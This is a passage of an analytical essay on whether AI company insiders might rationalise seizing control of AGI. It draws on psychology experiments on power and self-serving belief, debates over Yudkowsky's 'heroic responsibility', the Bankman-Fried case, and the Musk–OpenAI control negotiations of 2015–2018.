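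Participants in most of these studies had hardly any power. Nathanael Fast and colleagues' *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012) reports five experiments in which people who felt powerful were more overconfident in their decisions and lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when the experimenters made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they held power. That isn't very reassuring about AI executives, who have mostly experienced success recently.

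Three of the five experiments made people feel powerful by having them recall an episode from their lives, and brief methods like this have a mixed record. The best-known failure is "power posing". In a 2010 experiment with 42 people, holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes appeared to change participants' hormones and make them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, the participants said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour didn't change. Briefly feeling powerful may not affect people in the same way as having power.

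In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power over small sums of money. As leaders, they decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could increase their own share by reducing the group's total earnings. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

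Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. This would support AI insiders who say it matters who builds powerful AI first. The two papers measured different things, moral self-image in one and honesty in the other, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders as they went on holding power, which is closer to the situation of someone who has taken control and has to decide whether to give it back.

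### From a few dollars to an AI company

The sums in these experiments are tiny. Exley and Kessler's online participants chose between 50 and 60 cents for themselves, and hardly anyone in this literature stood to gain more than a few dozen dollars. The model behind the 2011 draft of the corruption game suggests how larger stakes might matter. In it, a dictator distorts their view of the recipient until the extra relief from guilt no longer outweighs the extra discomfort of believing something false. That discomfort includes the effort of ignoring evidence and the risk of bad decisions elsewhere. An AI insider has far more to gain, which would increase distortion, but also has more people ready to point out mistakes, which would reduce it. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

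AI insiders may find it easier than laboratory participants to keep a self-serving belief, because they have like-minded colleagues, while participants mostly decide alone. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical discussion of these experiments, argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it.

Insiders also choose their side, whereas the lawsuit experiment assigned roles at random, so the role must have caused the difference in judgement there. Someone who joins an AI company because they already think it is the most careful one held that belief before they had any shares or status to protect. Even a researcher with complete access to the company's staff might be unable to tell a sincere prior conviction from a self-serving one.

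As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested AI developers or executives for any of these biases. The results above give reasons to expect some bias, but they don't show how often an insider would wrongly see a need for control, which is the figure that matters most for Yudkowsky's argument.

Researchers could directly test whether employees of AI companies favor their own company's safety practices. They could write short descriptions of several companies' practices, remove the names, and have staff from each company and neutral specialists rate them. They could then give a second group from each company the same descriptions with the names included. If the first group agreed with the specialists but the second rated their own company higher, superior knowledge of its precautions would be a poor explanation for the difference, because everyone would have read the same descriptions.

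## Total personal responsibility becomes an ideal (2010–2022)

Yudkowsky, who in his 2008 posts had told people what they must not do however sure they felt, used his most popular work, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), to tell them never to stop until the job was done. He published the long fan fiction free online, in instalments, between 2010 and 2015. Its main character, Harry, is a boy with a scientific education who intends to fix the world. Many readers came to the rationalist community through the novel, which also gave the ideal of heroic responsibility its name.

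### A quarrel about telling the teacher

In chapter 75, Hermione Granger and several other girls have been fighting the school's bullies, and one of the girls, Hannah, has taken a beating. Harry has intervened with a show of magic instead of going to the staff, and he and Hermione argue about it. She says she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall and letting her take care of it. Harry replies that this is only what someone playing the part of a responsible girl would do. Under heroic responsibility, he says, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He rules out three excuses: that you followed the rules, that somebody else was in charge, and that you tried your best.

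Under LessWrong's definition, the hero may not shift any of this responsibility on to others. Ordinarily, a person's duty depends on their role. A pupil who sees bullying should report it, the teacher should then stop it, and if the teacher fails, that is the teacher's fault. Harry instead holds the pupil responsible for whether the bullying stops. The pupil may still hand the task to McGonagall, but if she fails, the pupil can't say "you should have got it right", only "I was wrong to trust you this much".

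The case of Mike McQueary shows the appeal of heroic responsibility. In 2001 McQueary, a junior football coach at Penn State University, saw the former coach Jerry Sandusky abusing a boy. He told his superiors, as procedure required, but they did not go to the police, and Sandusky remained free for another ten years. Heroic responsibility explains why most people feel that McQueary's duty did not end with his report.

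Many readers didn't take the phrase "always your fault" as a doctrine of blame, though it sounds like one. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes a reply from a discussion whose replies Yudkowsky had recommended. The reader argued that responsibility describes only "what you are willing to do about it", not what happened. On this reading, Harry is describing a way to choose one's next action rather than judging McGonagall or even himself.

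The novel includes a warning about the other reading. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, after Hermione has died, Professor Snape visits Harry and suggests that the staff may have meant him as an example of where taking the blame leads. He then admits that he left the notes under Hermione's pillow telling her where to find the bullies. She had taken on the problem herself, but Snape, for his own purposes, had chosen which parts of it she saw.

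### The drowning child and the weapons chemist

Philosophers had argued over similar ideas for decades. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argued more generally that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He added that it makes no difference how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

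This is close to Harry's claim that someone else being in charge is no excuse, and Singer's article later became a founding text of effective altruism. But Singer's principle limits how much people must sacrifice, and it requires them to help as much as they can within that limit, not to guarantee that the problem is solved. A donor who gives generously to famine relief has done what Singer asks even if the famine continues, while Harry would say that the job isn't finished.

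Bernard Williams attacked the underlying idea a year later in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. He called it negative responsibility, the view that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Williams thought anyone who judges acts purely by their results must accept this view, because on such a theory it doesn't matter who brings a result about.

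One of his examples reads today like a description of the AI industry. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A colleague offers him a job at a chemical and biological weapons laboratory, but George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research far more zealously. If only results count, George should take the job, and it is hard to see why he should feel torn.

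In the other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as an honoured guest, the chance to shoot one of them. If Jim accepts, the rest will go free, and if he declines, all twenty die. Williams was inclined to think that Jim should probably accept, but he objected to the idea that this is obvious. If Jim refuses, it is still the captain who kills the captives, and a theory that treats those deaths as an effect Jim produces through the captain leaves out the difference between Jim's projects and the captain's.

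Williams said that negative responsibility attacks people's integrity, by which he meant the connection between their actions and their deepest commitments. Someone who accepts it has to give up those commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the best result. How far George must go depends on how bad the other chemist is. By the same logic, the AI insiders who think worst of their rivals will believe they have the most extensive duties.

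The standard reply is that nineteen more people would die if Jim refused to kill, and that the captives have more at stake than he does. This reply is strong in the case of Jim, who knows exactly what will happen either way, but weaker in the case of George, who has only his colleague's word that the other candidate is zealous.

### What the ideal permits

Heroic responsibility spread well beyond the novel. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page lists about 40 related posts, dated from 2008 to 2026. Many are arguments over what someone who accepts the ideal may do.

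Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who worked as a nurse, applied the idea to a hospital in *A discussion of heroic responsibility* (2014). If a nurse suspects that a doctor has made the wrong diagnosis, and the patient's recovery is wholly her responsibility, telling the doctor isn't enough. She must press until the doctor changes course. But the doctor usually knows more about diagnosis than she does. If every nurse, porter and pharmacist did this, they would get in one another's way and burn out within a year. Hospitals work because most people do their own part well and rely on others to do theirs. A person who takes Harry's speech literally seems to assume that only the hero can be trusted to do their part.

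One commenter proposed the older principle of subsidiarity instead, under which whoever is best placed to deal with a problem should do so, and those further away should support them and take over only if they can't. For the bullies, he suggested telling McGonagall, watching what happened and escalating if the bullying continued. A defender of heroic responsibility answered that this plan was an excellent example of it, since institutions and powerful people are among the resources a hero can use.

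So the two sides could agree on a plan while disagreeing about the slogan. The critic's remaining complaint was that, in practice, people told to get the job done "no matter what" assume they must do it themselves, rather than calmly considering every option, including asking a teacher. He thought McQueary had needed the ability to recognise when a normally reliable system was about to fail. This seems right, and it matters for AI insiders because determination doesn't help anyone tell a company board or regulator that is failing from one that merely disagrees with them.

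A second objection concerns large groups. If 100 people each solve 1 percent of a problem, they solve all of it. A critic within effective altruism, who admitted that he often had the heroic mindset, imagined 100 people who each try to solve the whole problem and manage only a hundredth of a percent, so that together they solve 1 percent. He added that such people cut corners because they feel rushed, neglect unglamorous work such as management and maintenance, and talk themselves into long shots by treating a one-in-a-million chance as one in a hundred. His figures are invented. Another effective altruist replied that the world suffers far more from people who take too little responsibility, and that we notice the hero who makes things worse but not the thousands who could have helped and did nothing.

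*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post from November 2025, makes a different criticism, that people can take heroic responsibility for bad goals as well as good ones. A James Bond villain who builds a criminal empire also sets himself a bold goal, ignores social disapproval and doesn't wait for permission. Martin Luther King could have decided that a national civil rights movement wasn't his job, and Osama bin Laden could have decided the same about global jihad. Campaigners for new housing and the neighbours who will do anything to block it may be equally heroic in this sense. The post concludes that we should check whether a goal is right before cheering on the person pursuing it. A commenter replied that acting on one's beliefs is still a sign of moral strength, but that people are also to blame if they don't take care to find out whether those beliefs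 are true.

Defenders answer these objections by narrowing the ideal in two ways. Some say it applies only within moral limits. The hero must keep working until the job is done, but must not break basic moral rules or slip into motivated reasoning, and must also recognise when to give up. Others say it covers only problems a person has chosen to take on. One participant had objected that the world contains countless problems that nobody will solve, and that they can't all be his job. The reply was that people choose whether to take heroic responsibility for a business, a patient or a cause, and those who decide against it have not failed in any duty.

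With both limits, the ideal is fairly harmless and often admirable. But Harry's speech includes neither, and it lists following the rules among the excuses. Yudkowsky had already described the first limit in his posts on ethical injunctions, though someone who had read only the novel would not have seen it. The second does little to restrain an AI insider. Someone who takes responsibility for a car dealership knows roughly where the job ends, but almost everything is relevant to someone who chooses to take responsibility for humanity's survival, including what rival companies and governments do.

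Even so, total responsibility does not by itself imply taking control. E. D. Morel was a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s when he noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and brought back rubber. He worked out that the Congo's rulers were forcing people to collect the rubber. Stopping this was nobody's job at the company, but Morel took responsibility for it. He left and spent years campaigning against the abuses, and in 1908 King Leopold of Belgium had to give up his personal rule of the territory. Morel did this by publishing what he knew, and he never needed power over anyone. Responsibility like his leads to a power grab only if the person also believes that publicity, persuasion and law will all fail.

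### First-hand accounts of strain

Believing that the world's survival depends on you is a heavy burden. Jessica Taylor has given the most detailed public account of it. She did research from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she describes working there and attending events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.

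Taylor had turned down a job at Google and taken a pay cut because she thought AI alignment mattered more. She knew some people called MIRI a cult because its members believed the world's future depended on a small group that included many of them. This didn't trouble her, because she thought a small group might really be that important.

In 2017, she writes, MIRI's leaders began to expect human-level AI much sooner, and the institute became very secretive. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, arguing that discussing the question openly would bring AI sooner and endanger the world. When she doubted that human-level AI was close, someone in the community told her she must consider herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky.

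That October Taylor had a psychotic episode. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she hardly moved for several days because she was afraid of hurting the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was depressed for months. She asks whether this should surprise anyone, after people had spent more than a year encouraging her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world. She says that at least three other people in the immediate social circle also went into psychiatric hospitals.

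Other people quickly disputed what had caused all this. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander claimed that Taylor had left out the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who later became one of its critics. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor notes that her post's score on LessWrong fell from above 200 to 61 after Alexander's comment, which reached 382. She also notes that Yudkowsky was among those who called the omission misleading. Her former employer accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Another critic claimed that CFAR's staff looked down on outsiders for lacking their tools of reasoning. One former staff member replied that this matched nothing in their experience, and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there.

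Taylor's account can't show that the ideal made anyone ill. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several psychological problems at once, and she was losing sleep and frightened of the people around her. She acknowledges that many of the other cases are hard to attribute to either organisation, and that ordinary companies damage their employees too. Nobody has compared the rate of breakdowns in this community with that among similar people elsewhere. Her account is better evidence of how beliefs spread and persist there. Once colleagues regard open discussion as a danger to the world, anyone who doubts the group's forecast will find that doubt harder to test and may feel guilty for having it.

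Smaller accounts connect the strain to heroic responsibility more directly. One LessWrong user's friend threatened suicide and told him it would be his fault. He found the ideal "immensely toxic" in that situation, and got out only by deciding that his friend's life was not his responsibility. A commenter with an anxiety disorder wrote that people with such disorders already blame themselves for events they can't control, so "it's always your fault" is about the worst advice they could get. Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that people had pressed her to become more ambitious, as though she owed it to the world, when she preferred to support someone else's work. Yudkowsky endorsed her post and apologised.

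These people gained no power from their beliefs, and some suffered greatly for them, so it is hard to dismiss the whole outlook as a pretext. But their experience doesn't show how people with the same outlook act when they have money and authority.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the double-or-nothing bet

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sam Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, who suggested that he could do the most good by earning a lot of money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. He paid for AI safety research through a charitable fund and led a large investment in Anthropic. In November 2022 FTX didn't have the money to repay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits.

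He came to believe that a few people should acquire enormous resources because they would use them for everyone's good. This position is similar to "heroic responsibility", though he called himself a utilitarian and doesn't seem to have used that phrase.

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would take a bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth, doubling the world's value, and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, assuming the two Earths wouldn't interact, but noted that in practice one could hardly know the odds. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

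Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so every round looks like a gain of 2 percent. Surviving *n* rounds has a probability of 0.51 to the power *n*:

| Rounds played | Expected value (world today = 1) | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million |

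After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22 percent, but all of it comes from the 1-in-840 chance that the world survives and is worth 1,024 times as much as at the start. A player who maximises expected value would never stop, because each further round adds another 2 percent.

Many people conclude that something must be wrong with maximising expected value when everything is at stake. Even someone who accepts the principle should worry that the player has the odds slightly wrong. If the real chance of winning is 49 percent rather than 51, each round multiplies the expected value by 0.98, and ten rounds reduce it by 18 percent. Overestimating the chance of winning by two percentage points, a far smaller error than many in the experiments on self-serving belief, is enough to turn an expected gain into an expected loss. The player would also be risking the lives of eight billion people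 without their consent.

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors showed that Alameda had taken billions of dollars in FTX customer deposits and spent them on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations, while he assured customers that their money was safe. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. To convict him, the jury had to find that he meant to deceive people, but it didn't have to decide why. He has continued to deny that he intended to steal.

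Beliefs about his motives therefore rest on other evidence. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had at times been his girlfriend, testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his ethics, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She also said he had told her he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it more than twice as good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, which gave her a reason to blame him. But her account of the coin closely matches what he had told Cowen in public while FTX was still thriving.

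Other evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's ethical claims were a pretext. Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He replied that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot", though he later said he had meant corporate image-making, not his charitable aims. At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence. Ellison testified that he chose to drive a modest car partly because it was good for his image.

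That last detail weakens a test that rationalists have proposed for telling responsibility from ambition. They suggest that someone motivated by responsibility will turn down money and prestige, make sacrifices for ethical reasons and stay with the same problem for years, while someone seeking power will change causes when it benefits them. Small sacrifices made in public are easy to fake, so the test works better with large ones that nobody was supposed to see. Bankman-Fried had a clear opportunity to make one in June 2022, when Alameda's lenders wanted their money back. He could have let Alameda fail, but it took billions more from FTX customers to repay the lenders.

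Effective altruists responded quickly. MacAskill wrote that the movement had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought he was above them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who directed much of the giving by the movement's largest funder, had warned that trying to maximise any single idea of the good is dangerous, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation.

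These replies fairly answer the charge that effective altruism recommends fraud, but they are less convincing as a safeguard against it. MacAskill and others mostly defend honesty by its results, arguing that fraud destroys trust, ruins reputations and usually ends badly, as it did here. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried knew that utilitarians justify moral rules this way and thought the justification failed. If someone keeps a promise only as long as their own calculation supports it, anyone who relies on the promise is relying on that calculation.

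FTX also had little in place to stop him once his calculation went wrong. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, reported that many of its firms never held a board meeting. Ellison and two other senior colleagues, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, learned before the collapse that customers' money was missing. All three had moved in the same circle of effective altruists, and they kept working for him.

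## DeepMind and OpenAI set out to keep AGI from the wrong people (2010–2018)

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had read the first AI safety writers, and some knew Yudkowsky personally. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the technology he feared. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

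Both companies made plans to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, then found that they needed a lot of money and that the people who could supply it wanted control in return.

### DeepMind looks for a safe owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They aimed to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hardly anyone else was openly trying to build AGI, so they weren't responding to a particular rival. But Legg told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

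Elon Musk was an early investor in DeepMind. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), a critical blog post, quotes an account of a conversation between Musk and Hassabis at the factory of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said that colonising other planets was the most important project in the world, partly because people would need a refuge if AI went wrong. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them to Mars.

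Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million. Musk had tried to arrange a competing offer because he didn't want Google's co-founder Larry Page to control the future of AI. DeepMind's founders agreed to sell only if Google did not use their technology for military purposes and an ethics and safety board oversaw it. Facebook had reportedly offered more money but wouldn't accept such a board. If so, the founders gave up money to keep their conditions, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

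The conditions did little in practice. Google never disclosed who sat on the board, and by published accounts it met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk attended as one of the people who were supposed to supervise DeepMind, but seven weeks earlier he had agreed by email to Altman's plan for a competing laboratory.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, possibly like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control AGI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended these talks, and that a body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. By the time the founders asked for independence, they had already sold the company and had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving.

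### A laboratory to get there before Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk by email that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

Altman gave Musk no reason to think that Google would develop AI badly, but Musk may not have needed one. Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about digital minds, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, gives a similar account. In February 2016 Musk wrote to OpenAI's Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also feared that Hassabis could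 create an AGI dictatorship. Musk had some grounds for worrying about Page, but he doesn't explain in these emails why he also distrusted Hassabis, who was himself trying to move AGI out of a single company's control.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in June 2015. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. The plan would have kept Google from deciding humanity's future, but the hard decisions would have gone to five men from the technology industry whom the public had not chosen.

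Altman did see that money could bias people. He wanted researchers to have a large financial upside that didn't depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Two years later, OpenAI's founders were bargaining over shares in a company whose value would depend on what it built.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that said it would spread the benefits of AI widely rather than leave it in the hands of a few. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) whether sharing AI was safe. He argued that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it prevents a sole owner from gaining too much power. But in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes very quickly from below human level to far above it, sharing lets the most careless person get there first.

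On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Musk the article, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever wrote in the same message that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was a good way to recruit people for now.

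This was a reasonable answer to the danger of careless users, but it brought back the problem OpenAI was supposed to solve. If OpenAI kept its most powerful methods to itself, the public would have to rely on the company's promise to share the benefits, just as it would with Google.

### Hoffman's objection

Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI was making the danger worse. He thought DeepMind's comfortable lead had allowed it to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but that it could no longer do so safely once it had a credible competitor. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip some precautions to finish first. When the other team notices, it has even more reason to hurry. Publishing results would help more competitors join, some of them less careful than either.

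Hoffman thought it more likely that neither company was doing work relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did a different kind of harm by drawing money and attention away from people working directly on alignment. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder connected to effective altruism, had just made its biggest grant yet, to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman wrote that he hadn't found anyone worried about AI risk who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

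Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI and a former housemate of Hoffman's, replied in the comments. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position if he expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively, and whether he would have not intervened because an extra competitor is bad in general. Christiano said that another group with good enough intentions might even improve cooperation. He suspected that the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

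The case for founding OpenAI depends heavily on one's opinion of DeepMind. Suppose that, without a competitor, there is a 20 percent chance that DeepMind's owners end up with dictatorial power and a 10 percent chance of a fatal accident. Suppose also that a competitor halves the first risk but raises the second to 15 percent. The total risk falls from 30 percent to 25, so founding OpenAI helps. If the chance of dictatorship was only 8 percent to begin with, the total rises from 18 percent to 19, and founding OpenAI does harm. These figures are invented, and adding them assumes that the two disasters are equally bad. But someone in Musk's position who overestimated the danger from Hassabis could easily have started a harmful race while believing that he was preventing a tyranny.

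Christiano also said that a monopoly on AI had always been extremely unlikely. Other commenters pointed out that Facebook, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and a second Google laboratory, Google Brain, had large research groups before OpenAI existed. One blamed the race mainly on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and embarrassed governments and scientists across East Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance.

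These replies weaken Hoffman's argument, because one more competitor matters less in a field that already has several. But they weaken OpenAI's founding argument just as much, since there was little need to prevent a monopoly that was never likely. Hoffman's argument gained some support after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google hurried out a competing product and merged its two main AI laboratories within six months.

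Sarah Constantin, another commenter, argued that researchers have strong incentives to believe that the most important problems require no sacrifice of professional success. OpenAI let people work on AI safety within a normal machine learning career, so they had a reason to think that ordinary machine learning was the right approach to safety. She also noted that Open Philanthropy had given its largest grant to an organisation that employed two of Karnofsky's long-time friends and roommates. She wrote that this looked like nepotism from outside, although she didn't think personal ties were unfair in themselves. People tend to trust those they know, so they can think highly of one laboratory without being biased in favour of themselves.

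### Who would run the company?

In 2015, OpenAI's aim had been to stop anyone else from gaining an overwhelming lead in AI. By the summer of 2017, its leaders had decided they needed much more computing power than donations could buy. In July, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he wrote, it would have a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

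Many of the emails from this period are public because of Musk's later lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) published others that it selected in its own defense, under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. That claim seems to be true. After a meeting in July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and suggested that they might be another reason to change course.

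The founders then had to decide who would control the new company. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would give him nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one firm demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, whatever happened to the people involved. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company. Zilis had listed seven issues, including shares and working hours, so he may not have been objecting to this demand in particular.

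Musk made his own proposal on 13 September. He could appoint four directors, and three more seats would represent ordinary shareholders but in effect belong to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to twelve, or probably sixteen if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world.

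| Directors | Appointed by Musk | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

Musk's control would have ended only when he wanted it to. He would have lost his majority once an eighth director joined, but his proposal required each new director to be approved by all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every addition, and nobody could have removed them without help from Musk's side.

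All this may have been innocent. Musk was providing much of the money, and investors often want control of a young company. He said that 25 percent was the least influence he would be comfortable with in the long run, and that if everyone else they had asked to join the board opposed them, "we should probably lose". He believed that boards of sensible people hardly ever split over a single vote. He also wrote that he was very tired and didn't want to overcomplicate things, so he may not have noticed what his voting rule implied.

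OpenAI says that Musk also demanded to be chief executive and to own most of the shares. Its evidence for the second demand is a text message about a stake of "between 50-60", which it attributes to Zilis, though the conversation suggests that Brockman wrote it. Either way, it gives someone else's impression of Musk. According to OpenAI, Musk also said on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. If so, even his demand for money came from a plan to save humanity.

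### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, but also said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as the company approached AGI, even if he didn't yet intend to.

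Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. They also pointed out that he was worried about an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

They also wrote that they couldn't fully trust Altman's judgement because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. OpenAI's commentary on the email quotes only the criticism of Musk, though the full text is printed below it.

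They then wrote that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. "This is why we didn't push on the control", they explained. They had thought their shares were good enough, "so why worry?"

First-hand evidence of this kind is rare. Two founders of a leading AI company privately told the others involved that money had affected their judgement about who should control AGI. They had not checked whether Musk's proposal was safe, and their shares had made it comfortable not to, much as many people in the dictator game preferred not to find out what a stranger would get.

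Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that they had been afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and that imagining success had seemed so hubristic that they hadn't thought seriously about what it would mean. Either could explain their silence, so the email doesn't prove that money was the main cause. They may also have confessed their own faults to soften their criticism of Musk and Altman, but they could have done that by admitting only to fear, which would have been more flattering than admitting to greed.

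Unexpectedly, their bias nearly led them to hand control to someone else rather than take it themselves. This is worrying for any AI company that relies on senior staff to object if its leader goes too far, since senior staff usually own shares. They seem to have been stopped by the prospect of making a final commitment and by the example of Altman, who had "stood his ground" while they were ready to ignore the question. Altman wanted to be chief executive himself, so his ambition may have been a useful check on another ambitious man.

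Musk replied within minutes that he'd had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he wouldn't fund it without a firm commitment from them to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, but he did not respond to the questions about his motives. Two days later, Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to think.

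### Musk leaves

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google. He forwarded an email in which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Musk's car company, Tesla, argued that only Tesla could earn enough money to fund a serious competitor. OpenAI's leaders refused to join Tesla. In their September email, they had objected that a company with a duty to make money for its shareholders might not serve OpenAI's mission.

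Brockman's reply to Musk's warning is an unusually clear example of a founder's high opinion of his own group. He wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve the safety problem, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nobody had solved it by 2021, and OpenAI was still pausing its training runs over safety failures in 2026. But his prediction may have reflected general optimism rather than self-flattery about safety. In July 2017 Sutskever had wrongly predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, and that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool an AI.

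Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and should not be willing to destroy the world in a race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He clearly saw a good reputation as useful for gaining influence, but that doesn't mean he was insincere.

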